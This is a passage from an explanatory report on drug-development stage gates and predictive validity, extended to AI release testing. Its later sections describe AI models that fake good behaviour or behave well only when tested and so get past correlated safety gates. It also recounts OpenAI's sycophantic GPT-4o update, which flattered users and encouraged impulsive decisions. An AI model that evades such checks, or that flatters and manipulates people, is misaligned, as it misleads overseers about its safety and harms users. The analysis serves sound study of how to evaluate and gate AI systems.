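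Paul and colleagues proposed an approach they called "quick win, fast fail", in which a company seeks proof of concept in a small, early trial before it commits to full Phase II and Phase III programmes. More drugs fail early, so fewer enter the expensive phases, and those that do are more likely to succeed. The company can then put the savings into research on new targets and candidates.

Whether this saves money depends on how much the early test costs and how many failures it catches. By the same figures, about 4.8 drugs enter Phase II for every approval, and 3.1 of them fail there. Suppose an extra test catches half of those failures before Phase II. It avoids about $32 million of Phase II spending per approved drug, so it saves money only if it costs less than $6.7 million per candidate. At $3 million per candidate, the company saves $18 million per approved drug.

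If the test also stops one in ten of the drugs that would have passed Phase II, the company has to start more projects to end up with the same number of approvals. That costs about $27 million, which is more than the test saves. A test that also caught drugs bound to fail in Phase III would be worth much more, since each of those trials costs $89 million. But a cheap test also has to be fairly accurate, and small trials run in a hurry are often inaccurate.

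### Chorus

Lilly had already built a small, separately run unit called Chorus to work this way. Its experienced drug developers planned each project and hired outside firms to do the laboratory work, manufacturing and trials. Chorus took drug candidates only as far as proof of concept and handed over those that reached it for later development, so its staff had less reason to continue work on a weak one.

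In 2015 Owens and colleagues reported that Chorus had been three to ten times as productive as conventional development. The range is wide and covers only the work up to proof of concept. If that means everything up to the end of Phase II cost a third as much, the $454 million per approved drug would fall to about $256 million. At a tenth of the cost, it would fall to $187 million. Either would be a large improvement, but most of the remaining cost would be for Phase III.

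The saving also depends on how well the drugs do after the unit hands them over. A lean proof-of-concept trial may give less information about dose, side effects and which patients benefit. If the drugs cost a third as much to bring through Phase II but passed Phase III only 50% of the time instead of 65.5%, the company would lose about two-fifths of what it had saved. So Chorus's record at proof of concept isn't enough to tell how much it saved Lilly per approved drug.

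How projects came to Chorus also matters. Schuhmacher, Gassmann and colleagues (2018), in *Open innovation and external sources of innovation*, argue that separate units suit fairly self-contained work, while a central organisation has the advantage where proof of concept takes large, long trials and deep expertise in development, regulation and the market. A sensible company would therefore send its small unit drugs that it could test quickly, such as one that lowers something measurable in the blood within weeks, and keep a drug meant to slow dementia over several years in the main organisation. This division makes sense, but it makes the small unit look more productive than it would with an average mix of projects. Only random assignment, or a careful match between similar drugs, would separate the unit's effect from that of the projects it received.

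Lilly's overall results from those years show no obvious benefit from Chorus. According to a 2016 count by Schuhmacher and colleagues, the company spent $40.2 billion on research and development from 2006 to 2014 and won FDA approval for four new drugs, or about $10 billion per drug. Pfizer spent $6.6 billion per new drug and AstraZeneca $6.4 billion. This is weak evidence against Chorus, because four approvals is a small number and development takes around 14 years, so most of those drugs must have started before the unit could have influenced them.

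## Whether the drug reforms worked

AstraZeneca and Pfizer calculated their success rates from their own records, and each chose its own starting point, years and method. Outside researchers can't check those records, but they can count the drugs in public trial registers and see how many the FDA approved.

### Three companies among eighteen

Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) did this for 18 large companies in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*. They counted the active ingredients each company had in registered trials between 2006 and 2022, then compared that number with its first FDA approvals in the same years. The last column of the table shows how many approvals each company would have had at the pooled rate for all 18.

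| | Active ingredients in trials | First approvals | Likelihood of approval | Approvals at the pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | 129 | 17 | 13.2% | 17 |
| Pfizer | 234 | 27 | 11.5% | 31 |
| Lilly | 108 | 12 | 11.1% | 14 |
| All 18 companies | 2,092 | 274 | 13.1% | 274 |

The study's headline average is 14.3%, because it gives every company equal weight whatever its size. (Amgen's rate, the highest at 22.8%, doesn't match its own counts. Thirteen approvals from 95 active ingredients is 13.7%, which would bring the average down to 13.8%.)

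On this measure, the three reformers look ordinary. AstraZeneca won as many approvals as the pooled rate predicts, and the shortfalls at Pfizer and Lilly are small enough to be due to chance.

AstraZeneca's own figures are very different, partly because they cover a different stretch of development. The share of its drugs that got from candidate nomination to the end of Phase III rose from 4% to 19%. That measure counts drugs that failed before human trials and leaves out the FDA's decision. If we adjust for those two steps using Sertkaya and colleagues' averages, 4% and 19% become roughly 5% and 25% of the drugs entering Phase I. The outside figure of 13.2% lies between the two. A 13% average could come from a company that improved from 5% to 25% partway through the period or from one that stayed at 13% throughout.

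The period also ends too early to tell us much about drugs chosen under the new rules, because a drug usually takes eight to ten years to get from its first human trial to approval. Suppose a company starts human trials of ten drugs a year, each successful drug takes nine years, and the success rate doubles from 10% to 20% for drugs that start in 2012 or later. The approvals from 2006 to 2022 would come from drugs that started between 1997 and 2013, so the higher rate would apply to only the last two years of starts. The company would win 19 approvals instead of 17. It started 170 drugs between 2006 and 2022, so its measured success rate would be 11.2% instead of 10%, even though the true rate had doubled.

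The method can also make a company look more successful than it is if the company shrinks its pipeline, as AstraZeneca did. Drugs from earlier years, when the pipeline was larger, keep coming up for approval while the company adds fewer new ones to the total.

Pfizer's published rate starts at Phase I, so it is easier to compare. It ranged from 5% to 21% over periods within the study's years, and 11.5% is a plausible average. Lilly's argument was mainly about cost, which an approval rate doesn't measure.

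Schuhmacher and colleagues also compared the number of Phase I and Phase III trials at each company. A company that tries many compounds in people and drops most of them early should have a high ratio of Phase I to Phase III trials. They give Pfizer's search for early signs of clinical activity as an example of this approach. All three reformers are among the eight companies with the highest ratios. Those eight won approval for 12.9% of their active ingredients, compared with 13.3% for the other ten. Stopping drugs sooner should save money rather than raise the approval rate, so the similar rates are not evidence against stopping early. But they also give no evidence that these companies were choosing better drugs.

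Approval counts are a poor guide to commercial success. AbbVie had the lowest rate of the 18 companies, at 8.1%, but its arthritis drug Humira brought in almost $200 billion. *Analysis of pharma R&D productivity* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) compared what companies earned from new drugs with what they spent on research between 2001 and 2020. AstraZeneca and Lilly earned more than they spent, and Pfizer did not. This comparison is an even weaker test of the reforms, because half of the period came before them and one very successful drug can decide the result.

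### Success rates across the industry

If the whole industry improved after 2010, the reformers may have improved with it. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, looked for such a trend in data on more than 21,000 compounds. The overall success rate fell from 11.2% in the three years to 2005 to 5.2% in the three years to 2013, and then began to rise. Success rates in different disease areas largely moved together, which suggests a common cause. Possible causes they mention include more careful companies, better selection of patients and a wave of scientific breakthroughs, such as cancer drugs that work through the immune system.

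Their results also show how much a success rate depends on how researchers calculate it. Multiplying the observed pass rates for each phase gives 6.9% for 2000 to 2015. Following each drug through development for each disease, and assuming it passed any phase with missing records if it reached the next one, gives 13.8%. Counting only the main disease for each drug gives 21.6%. All three figures come from the same database and years, so a company that compares its own rate with an industry average needs to check that both use the same method.

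*The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) separates established pharmaceutical companies from biotech companies, which are generally younger and smaller. It counts one drug for one disease as a project, and its table gives the percentage of projects that entered a stage but did not reach the next one within four years.

| Stage | Pharma, 2000–2009 | Pharma, 2010–2013 | Biotech, 2000–2009 | Biotech, 2010–2013 |
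|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 86.8% | 85.2% | 90.3% | 82.2% |
| Phase I | 62.2% | 58.9% | 59.6% | 54.2% |
| Phase II | 77.7% | 78.7% | 82.2% | 77.5% |
| Phase III | 64.3% | 66.4% | 78.2% | 64.1% |

Biotech companies improved significantly at every stage in the table, but pharmaceutical companies did not improve significantly at any of them. Their failure rate in Phase II, where the reformers had concentrated, rose slightly. The four-year limit makes the Phase III figures hard to interpret. Wong and colleagues put the median Phase III trial at 3.8 years, so many slow successes must count as failures. The data also stop with projects that entered a stage in 2013, only two years after AstraZeneca introduced its five questions. Still, they show no sign that the reforms had improved success rates at large companies as a group by then.

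There is also little sign that companies were learning to stop weak drugs sooner. Wong and colleagues found that Phase II trials of drugs that went no further ended about eight months earlier than trials of drugs that advanced. If companies had become quicker to spot failures, this gap should have widened, but it stayed about the same throughout the study period. Pammolli and colleagues found that companies abandoned projects from the 2000s earlier than projects from the 1990s, but that change came before the reforms.

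More recent figures are mostly discouraging. pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling* reports that drugs' likelihood of approval fell from 10.4% in 2014 to 6.7%, according to a database run by the company Citeline. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that Phase III success rates have also dipped, and attributes the declines to harder biology and crowded markets.

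IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells data on them, combines success rates with the length and complexity of trials in a productivity index. The index stayed above 15 until 2019, fell to 10.9 in 2023 and rose to 11.7 in 2024 (Roland, 2025, *Global Trends in R&D 2025*). IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the improvement did not last. Success rates were unchanged in 2025, while development times went back up to their longest in a decade (Roland, 2026, *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*).

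Financial returns look better, but the reason is a new class of obesity and diabetes drugs, known as GLP-1s, and has little to do with gates. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* estimates that 20 large companies can expect a 7.0% return on their late-stage drugs in 2025, up from 5.9% a year earlier. Without GLP-1s, the return would be 2.9%, down from 3.8%. Lilly sells one of the leading GLP-1s, so its recent commercial success is not evidence for "quick win, fast fail". The average cost of bringing a drug to market rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, according to figures in Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*. Deloitte's sample grew from 12 companies to 20 over that time, but that is unlikely to explain why the cost more than doubled.

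### Other explanations for the gains

An industry-wide rise in success rates can't explain AstraZeneca's results. By the company's comparison, the industry average fell from 6% to 4% while AstraZeneca's rate rose, and the recovery that Wong and colleagues found came only near the end of AstraZeneca's second period. It is just as hard to attribute Pfizer's high rates between 2016 and 2020 to an industry trend, because Citeline's long-run figures show industry rates falling.

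Luck is a more serious possibility, since companies tend to reform after a bad run that was likely to end anyway (regression to the mean). The 18 companies in the 2025 study averaged between four and five approvals every five years. Even if all 18 were equally good, chance alone would leave about one of them with no more than one approval in a five-year period. That company would probably reform, and its approvals would probably then quadruple even if the reforms had no effect.

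The end of a run of bad luck could account for much of Pfizer's climb from 2%, especially since its success rate has dropped back to 8%. It explains less of AstraZeneca's rise. A company whose bad luck ends should return to about the average, but AstraZeneca went from slightly below the average to almost five times the average, which luck alone could explain only if a bad run was followed by a remarkably good one.

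Another possibility is that the companies moved into easier diseases, but the evidence suggests that AstraZeneca did not. Its chosen areas included cancer and respiratory disease. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* puts the likelihood of approval at 4.5% for respiratory drugs, the lowest of any disease area, and 4.7% for cancer drugs. Wong and colleagues' figures imply that moving a tenth of a typical pipeline from other diseases into cancer would lower its overall success rate by nearly two percentage points. AstraZeneca may still have picked the easier problems within these areas.

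Better science probably helped, and much of it was available to everyone. Roland, Fox and Baker say in *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* that choosing targets with genetic support could double a company's overall success rate. Wong and colleagues found that drugs whose trials used biomarkers to select patients succeeded 10.3% of the time, compared with 5.5% for other drugs. The advantage disappeared when they also included trials still evaluating a new biomarker. A biomarker seems to help once scientists know that it works, which limits what a company can gain just by requiring one.

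AstraZeneca's five questions made teams look for this kind of evidence, so in one sense genetics and biomarkers are how the reform worked. But a rival that adopted the same science without new gates might have done just as well. To credit the gates, we would need to know that AstraZeneca's teams used the evidence more, or acted on it more honestly, than teams elsewhere.

New kinds of drug may also have raised success rates. Antibodies and other large molecules now make up 55% of the late-stage drugs that Deloitte follows. Roland, Fox and Baker write that antibodies used to pass early trials much more often than small molecules, although the gap has closed as small molecules have become safer. This might have helped Pfizer, which moved beyond small molecules. It is less likely to have helped AstraZeneca, if BioCentury was right that the company's results came mostly from conventional drugs.

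BioCentury's other point, that those results came from well-established targets, is harder to dismiss. A company can raise its success rate by working on proteins that other companies' drugs have already shown to matter, but patients may gain little from another drug of the same kind. Companies are often tempted to do this, and Deloitte's *Be brave, be bold* found that more than half of the 20 companies had a late-stage antibody against the same cancer target, PD-1.

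Pammolli and colleagues offer some evidence against the safe-target explanation across the industry as a whole. They scored each project's novelty by how rarely its disease or mechanism had appeared in earlier projects, and found that drugs that reached the market were more novel than those that failed. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because drugs that had reached the market by 2017 tended to start earlier, when the database contained fewer projects that could lower their novelty scores. An industry-wide pattern also doesn't show how novel AstraZeneca's successes were.

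Drugs that a company buys from others can distort its success rate in a similar way. Suppose a company takes 20 of its own drugs into Phase I and wins approval for two. It also buys three drugs that are about to enter Phase III, and two of those are approved. Its success rate is then four out of 23, or 17%, although only 10% of its own drugs were approved. At the pass rates given earlier, about 14 drugs would have entered Phase I elsewhere for three to reach Phase III. Counting all 14 instead of just the three lowers the company's rate to 12%.

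According to Deloitte, large companies obtained 61% of their late-stage drugs from outside, so the effect could be large. But obtaining drugs this way doesn't guarantee success, since Deloitte also found that companies terminate them more often than drugs they developed themselves.

Finally, recent success rates can look too high because failures take longer to show up. A company announces a Phase III trial when a drug passes Phase II but may announce nothing when it fails, so Wong and colleagues waited 540 days after the last Phase II trial before counting the drug as a failure. If three out of ten drugs start Phase III within a year and the company drops the other seven, the success rate at the end of that year is three out of three, because the seven failures haven't been counted yet. In their data, the success rate for cancer drugs rises from 2.5% in 2014 to 8.3% in 2015, the last year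 covered, and they warn that the 2015 figure is probably too high.

Even a company with complete records of the projects it stopped can be misled by early pass rates. If managers relax the early gates, pass rates in Phases I and II rise at once, but the extra failures show up in Phase III only years later. Roland, Fox and Baker describe an imaginary company whose overall success rate rises from 11% to 12%. Its cost per approved drug falls from $2.8 billion to $2.5 billion if the improvement comes from a stricter Phase I, but rises to $2.9 billion if it comes from letting more drugs through Phases I and II, so that more of them fail in Phase III.

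Most of these explanations could be tested with records that the companies already have.

| Possible explanation | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Recovery from a bad run | Companies with equally bad results around 2010 that did not reform |
| Industry-wide change | Yearly results for reforming and other companies, calculated in the same way |
| Easier diseases | Results before and after the reform within the same disease |
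| Better science or new drug types | Results for drugs with similar genetic evidence and of the same type, at companies with and without the new gates |
| Safer targets | Drugs aimed at targets that no approved drug had yet used |
| Bought-in drugs | Drugs that the company discovered itself, followed from candidate nomination |
| Unfinished drugs | Drugs that started in the same year, followed for at least ten years |

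A single company may test too few drugs for a before-and-after comparison to detect even a doubling of its success rate. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, a researcher would need about 200 drugs from before the reform and 200 from after it. AstraZeneca had 129 active ingredients in trials over 17 years. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25%, roughly what the company reports, would take only about 50 drugs in each group, so complete records could confirm or refute its claim.

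### Good drugs that companies stopped

Success rates give little information about the good drugs that companies dropped because of a stricter gate. If a company stops a drug before its first human trial, a rate that starts at Phase I doesn't include it. If the company stops it later, it counts as a failure, whether it was toxic or merely unprofitable.

AstraZeneca's totals suggest that it could select projects more strictly, and start far fewer, without ending up with fewer drugs. The 287 programmes of 2005 to 2010 would yield about 11 successes at a 4% success rate, while the 76 programmes of 2012 to 2016 would yield about 14 at 19%. These figures are rough comparisons, not forecasts, because the rates combine drugs at different stages.

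Stricter selection probably explains only part of the improvement in AstraZeneca's success rate. At its old pace, the company would have started about 239 programmes in five years, and nine or ten would have succeeded. If a perfect gate had cut those 239 to 76 and kept every eventual success, the success rate would have been about 13%, well short of the actual 19%. Unless the company was also lucky, it must have found better candidates or given them better trials, with the right dose and the right patients. Pfizer's figures led to a similar conclusion.

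Companies also stop drugs for reasons unrelated to whether they work. Epistemic AI (2026), a software company, announced an analysis of terminated Phase II and Phase III trials under a headline that gave strategic business decisions as the leading reason. This is weak evidence because the company was promoting its own product, but it is consistent with Deloitte's advice that drug companies sell off drugs, "even those with potential", where competition makes success unlikely. Such a decision can be right for shareholders even if it is wrong for patients who might have benefited from the drug.

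A few wrong stops become known when another company buys an abandoned drug and wins approval for it, or when a rival succeeds with a similar drug against the same target. These cases don't show how often wrong stops happen.

A company could estimate how often it rejects good drugs by choosing some of its rejected drugs at random and testing them anyway. At $21 million for each Phase II programme, testing ten would cost $210 million. Few companies would pay that much for such an uncertain answer, since if one rejected drug in 20 was good, there would be only a 40% chance that the ten included any.

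### How strong the case is

The case against volume targets is strong. AstraZeneca's own review shows that these targets helped fill its pipeline with weak projects, and the company later ran about a quarter as many programmes without an obvious loss of successful drugs. It is also well established that late failures are expensive and that developers need to check that a drug reaches its biological target.

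The reforms plausibly caused much of AstraZeneca's improvement. The reported rise is too large to be an industry trend and hard to explain by luck, and the company achieved it while working on difficult diseases. The main doubts are about how novel its targets were and how many drugs the 19% is based on. The case for Pfizer is weaker because its rate has varied so much, and Lilly has shown savings only up to proof of concept.

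Nobody outside the companies knows how much the gates themselves contributed and how much came from the better evidence that teams brought to them. Judging by the arithmetic at both AstraZeneca and Pfizer, better drugs and better trials seem to have mattered more than a greater willingness to stop projects. There is no good estimate of how many useful drugs the stricter gates stopped. Volume targets have had few defenders in the research literature for years, but Roland, Fox and Baker report that they are still common in early research and that companies still reward people for meeting them.

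## Why better tests matter more than more candidates

A mathematical model by Scannell and Bosley helps explain how AstraZeneca could run far fewer projects without obviously losing successful drugs. The model treats each gate as a classifier, a rule that sorts candidates into "yes" and "no", and calculates how a series of imperfect gates changes the mix of good and bad candidates.

### How gates change the odds

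Two numbers describe a gate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good candidates that it passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad candidates that it passes. If a company starts with A good candidates and U bad ones, the odds of good to bad after three gates are:

(A / U) × (TPR₁ / FPR₁) × (TPR₂ / FPR₂) × (TPR₃ / FPR₃)

Each rate covers only the candidates that reach that gate. A test that catches 90% of all toxic drugs may catch very few of the toxic drugs that a similar test has already let through.

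Suppose a company has 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are good, so the odds that any one candidate is good are 1 to 99. Each of its three gates passes 80% of the good candidates. The table compares gates that pass 40% of the bad ones with gates that pass 20%.

| | Good candidates left | Bad candidates left | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gates | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After three gates with an FPR of 0.4 | 51 | 634 | 7.5% |
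| After three gates with an FPR of 0.2 | 51 | 79 | 39% |

The company ends up with 51 good drugs either way, but with the better gates it pays for trials of 79 bad ones instead of 634. If it had kept the weaker gates and doubled the number of candidates, it would have 102 good drugs and 1,267 bad ones, and the share of good ones would still be 7.5%. A volume target doesn't raise that share, even if teams keep to their standards.

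The company would also gain less from gates that never rejected a good drug. With a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.4, 13.6% of the drugs that passed would be good. When bad candidates are this common, most of the improvement has to come from passing fewer of them.

### Predictive validity as a correlation

A gate's TPR and FPR both change when the company moves the threshold. To compare the tests themselves, Scannell and Bosley define predictive validity as the Pearson correlation between candidates' scores on a test and their results on the outcome that matters. A correlation of 0 means the scores carry no useful information about the outcome, and a correlation of 1 means they rank the candidates perfectly. The definition covers all candidates, including those the company would reject.

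Scannell and Bosley found that raising this correlation by 0.1 often improves the choice of candidates more than testing ten times as many, and sometimes more than testing a hundred times as many. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, gives an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good enough to work in people. The table adds average scores calculated from the model's assumptions. Scores and quality are in standard deviations above the average candidate, and a drug needs a quality of at least 3.1 to work.

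| | Correlation | Candidates tested for each one chosen | Average test score of those chosen | Average true quality | Chance that a chosen drug is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 10,000 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 5% |
| Better test | 0.5 | 10,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 10% |
| More candidates | 0.4 | 400,000 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 10% |

On average, a candidate's true quality is its test score multiplied by the correlation between the two. Extremely high scores are so rare that testing 40 times as many candidates raises the winning score only from 4.0 to 4.8, and with a correlation of 0.4, on average only 40% of that gain reflects higher quality. A better test raises the correlation, so more of the entire score reflects true quality.

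Testing more candidates helps little unless the test is good. If the correlation between test results and real outcomes is 0.2, testing a hundred times as many candidates raises the chance of choosing a good drug from about 1% to 1.6%, while raising the correlation to 0.3 brings it to 2.3%.

The search for antibiotics may be a real example. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes, partly in infected mice, and found the first sulfa drug. One of his early successes protected mice but did nothing to bacteria in a dish, because the body had to convert it into its active form. The cheaper dish test alone would have rejected it. By the late 1990s companies were testing huge collections of compounds against isolated bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 of these searches, with up to 500,000 compounds each, and found no broad-spectrum drug worth taking into trials. Many compounds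 that blocked an isolated protein probably never built up inside living bacteria.

Scannell and colleagues show that if Domagk's tests had a correlation of 0.8 and modern tests 0.2, the best of 200 compounds in his tests would be more likely to succeed than the best of ten million in the modern ones. Under the assumptions used in the table, the chances would be about 11% for the best of the 200 and 2% for the best of the ten million. But nobody measured those correlations. The modern companies also wanted drugs that worked against many kinds of bacteria, which is harder, and their collections contained few suitable compounds.

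Scannell and Bosley suggest that a similar change helps explain why drug research became less productive while its tools improved greatly. The best laboratory and animal models led to good drugs, which left little reason to keep using those models. Researchers moved on to diseases with worse models, and companies adopted tests that were fast and cheap but less predictive. A small fall in average predictive validity could have cancelled out enormous gains in speed. This remains a hypothesis because nobody has a historical record of predictive validity.

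AI developers meet the same limit when they have a model generate many answers and use a checker to choose one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that if the checker accepts some wrong answers, generating more answers raises the success rate only up to the share of accepted answers that are right. On one set of mathematics problems, a small model produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%.

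These results assume that there are a great many possible candidates, that fewer than about one in ten are good, and that the company selects only a small fraction. Those assumptions fit the search for a drug much better than they fit Phase II or III. They also fit a frontier AI lab poorly, because it has a handful of models and no reason to think that 99% of them are unfit for release. The odds formula still applies to the lab, but the estimate of how many more candidates would match the benefit of a better test does not.

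### Several tests in a row

One good test can work better than several mediocre ones combined. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of the candidates are good, each test passes the top tenth, and each test correlates as strongly with the others as with the outcome. With a single test at a correlation of 0.9, a company has to screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds. It has to screen 33 with two tests at 0.7 and 70 with three at 0.6, and the candidates that pass are still less likely to be good than those that pass the single test.

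Extra tests help most when they measure something the existing tests don't. Toxicity and effectiveness tests work well together because a drug's result on one is a poor guide to its result on the other. But few candidates do well on both, so the company has to start with more.

A second test can even make the selection worse if it agrees closely with the first but has little to do with the outcome. For example, two animal tests might both respond to a quirk of mouse biology, with the second responding to almost nothing else. Among drugs that pass the first test, a high score on the second is then a sign that the quirk produced both results, rather than the drug's value to patients. Agreement between tests is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

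Companies rarely know a gate's error rates, but *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* (Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues, 2022) estimates them for a chip that exposes living human liver cells to a drug. The study used 27 drugs whose effects on patients' livers were already known. Among the 18 tested on cells from two donors, the chip flagged 13 of the 15 toxic drugs, or 87%, and none of the three harmless ones. The toxic drugs had all passed animal testing, so the 87% is closer to the figure a company needs, which is the share of toxic drugs the chip would catch among those that pass the company's existing gates.

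The result is less certain than it sounds, because a test that wrongly flagged half of all harmless drugs would still clear all three in the study one time in eight. Ewart and colleagues also used the same drugs to choose the final threshold, setting it to catch as many toxic ones as possible without a false alarm. Many of the researchers work for Emulate, which makes the chip. Even so, few gates in drug development, and probably fewer in AI, have been through a comparable test.

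### Two safety gates

The odds formula applies to safety if "good" means safe. Suppose a lab puts 1,000 models through a gate and 100 of them are unsafe. The gate stops 80% of the unsafe models and 10% of the safe ones. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Unsafe models passed | Safe models passed | Unsafe share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One gate | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
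| Two independent gates | 4 | 729 | 0.5% |
| Two gates that always agree | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Two gates that miss the same unsafe models but stop different safe ones | 20 | 729 | 2.7% |

An independent second gate stops 80% of the unsafe models that got past the first, while one with the same blind spots stops none of them. In the last row, the second gate makes the result slightly worse, because it removes more safe models and leaves all 20 unsafe ones. The lab would see two passes in each of the last three rows, and could not tell from them which row applied.

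Gates may share blind spots when they use the same AI model to grade the results, or when they all depend on the tested model not realising it is being tested. Using graders from different companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three leading models from different developers to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the two safety gates' errors had that correlation, 13 of the 100 unsafe models would pass both, and 1.6% of all models that passed would be unsafe. That is closer to the result for one gate than for two independent gates.

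Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed on how two sentences were logically related, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Neither study tested release decisions, where judges' errors could be more or less correlated. But Hossain and colleagues found that strong and weak models shared few errors, so a lab may learn more from a different kind of judge than from another of its best models.

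Asking the same judge again can also backfire. Suppose a judge accepts a right answer 90% of the time and a particular wrong answer 70% of the time. If a lab asks three times and takes the majority verdict, the right answer passes 97% of the time and the wrong one 78%. The wrong answer's pass rate rises by a larger proportion, so a smaller share of the accepted answers will be right. Iyengar found that real AI judges met this condition for backfiring on one set of mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

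The training methods meant to make models safe can share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures were perfectly correlated. They compared seven methods and concluded that three of the cheapest, which train a model on feedback from people, other AI models or a weaker supervisor, share almost all their weaknesses. A model that had learned early to fake good behaviour might get past all three. Their comparison rests on argument rather than experiments, and they call it exploratory.

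A lab can also undo the benefit of a gate by resubmitting a model until it passes. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing, and the lab makes small changes and resubmits it after each failure, it has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts. This assumes that the changes leave the danger in place and that the attempts are independent. Real attempts would be partly correlated, which lowers the figure, but adjusting the model to fit the test could raise it. A gate's error rate therefore means little unless the lab also reports how many versions it tried.

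### Limits of the model

Scannell and Bosley's main results assume that test scores and outcomes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same relationship between them at every level. They often, but not always, got similar results with other distributions. The assumption matters most at the extremes, where a company finds its winners. In their model, a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be good. But a real test may give its highest scores to candidates that exploit a flaw in it, and Iyengar's analysis shows that picking the top scorer can then be worse than picking at random from all the candidates that passed.

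A single correlation can also hide the most important failure. A safety test might rank a hundred ordinary models almost perfectly but miss a dangerous one that behaves well only during tests. The test's correlation would still be very high, and the lab would release the dangerous model.

The lack of a final measurement is a bigger obstacle for AI safety. Even drug companies lack one for the candidates they reject, and Scannell and colleagues write that predictive validity "largely defeats direct measurement". They recommend running tests on drugs whose effects in people are already known, as the Liver-Chip study did. Distinguishing reliably between correlations of 0.5 and 0.7, they note, would take hundreds of examples. An AI lab has no collection of models known to be catastrophically dangerous. It could train models with deliberate flaws and count how many its gates catch, but those flaws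 may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

A lab can compare its forecasts of common misbehaviour with what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Labs cannot check forecasts of rare disasters this way, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that testing before release cannot identify every way a model might fail.

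The share of good candidates among those passed also doesn't reflect how much harm each mistake does. AstraZeneca's early trials could tolerate more wrong passes because later trials followed, but no further test follows the last gate before an irreversible release. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines how this harm affects the best number of attempts for AI models that keep generating answers until one passes an imperfect check. If returning a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, that number is zero for almost every model.

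If releasing an unsafe model does 100 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, the lab should release a model only when the odds that it is safe are better than 100 to 1. In the earlier example, a model that has passed one gate has odds of about 40 to 1, which is too low. Passing two independent gates raises the odds to 182 to 1, but if the gates' errors have a correlation of 0.56, the odds rise only to about 60 to 1.

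The lab could instead make its single gate stricter. If the gate stopped 95% of unsafe models and 40% of safe ones, the odds that a model that passed was safe would reach 108 to 1, but the lab would hold back 360 of its 900 safe models, compared with 171 under two independent gates.

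## The GPT-4o update that passed its release tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after good results on most of its tests. It began withdrawing the update four days later because the model had become sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

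The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff monitoring the model could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed its system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In a second, more detailed account, it said the update combined several changes that had each looked useful when tested alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

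### What OpenAI measured

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests (fixed sets of prompts) | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers about topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the release |
| Expert testers | How the model feels to talk to | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |
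| A/B test (a small share of users gets the new version) | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI did not tell its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

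The update had good test results, but a few experienced people had a vague sense that something was wrong with it. OpenAI decided to release it anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's release process lacked at least two of the five parts of a usable gate. OpenAI had no evidence on the danger that mattered, like Massengill's laboratory, which checked its elixir's flavour but not its toxicity. OpenAI also had no rule for conflicting evidence. AstraZeneca's three-outcome rule requires a team to decide before a trial how it will resolve an unclear result, but OpenAI had to decide afterwards, when a popular update was ready to release.

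The A/B test was also a poor check on this update because it counted thumbs up and thumbs down, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up. A sycophantic model could therefore be more likely to pass than a good one. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 10% of updates are sycophantic, and 90% of those pass the test compared with 60% of the others, then passing raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 14%.

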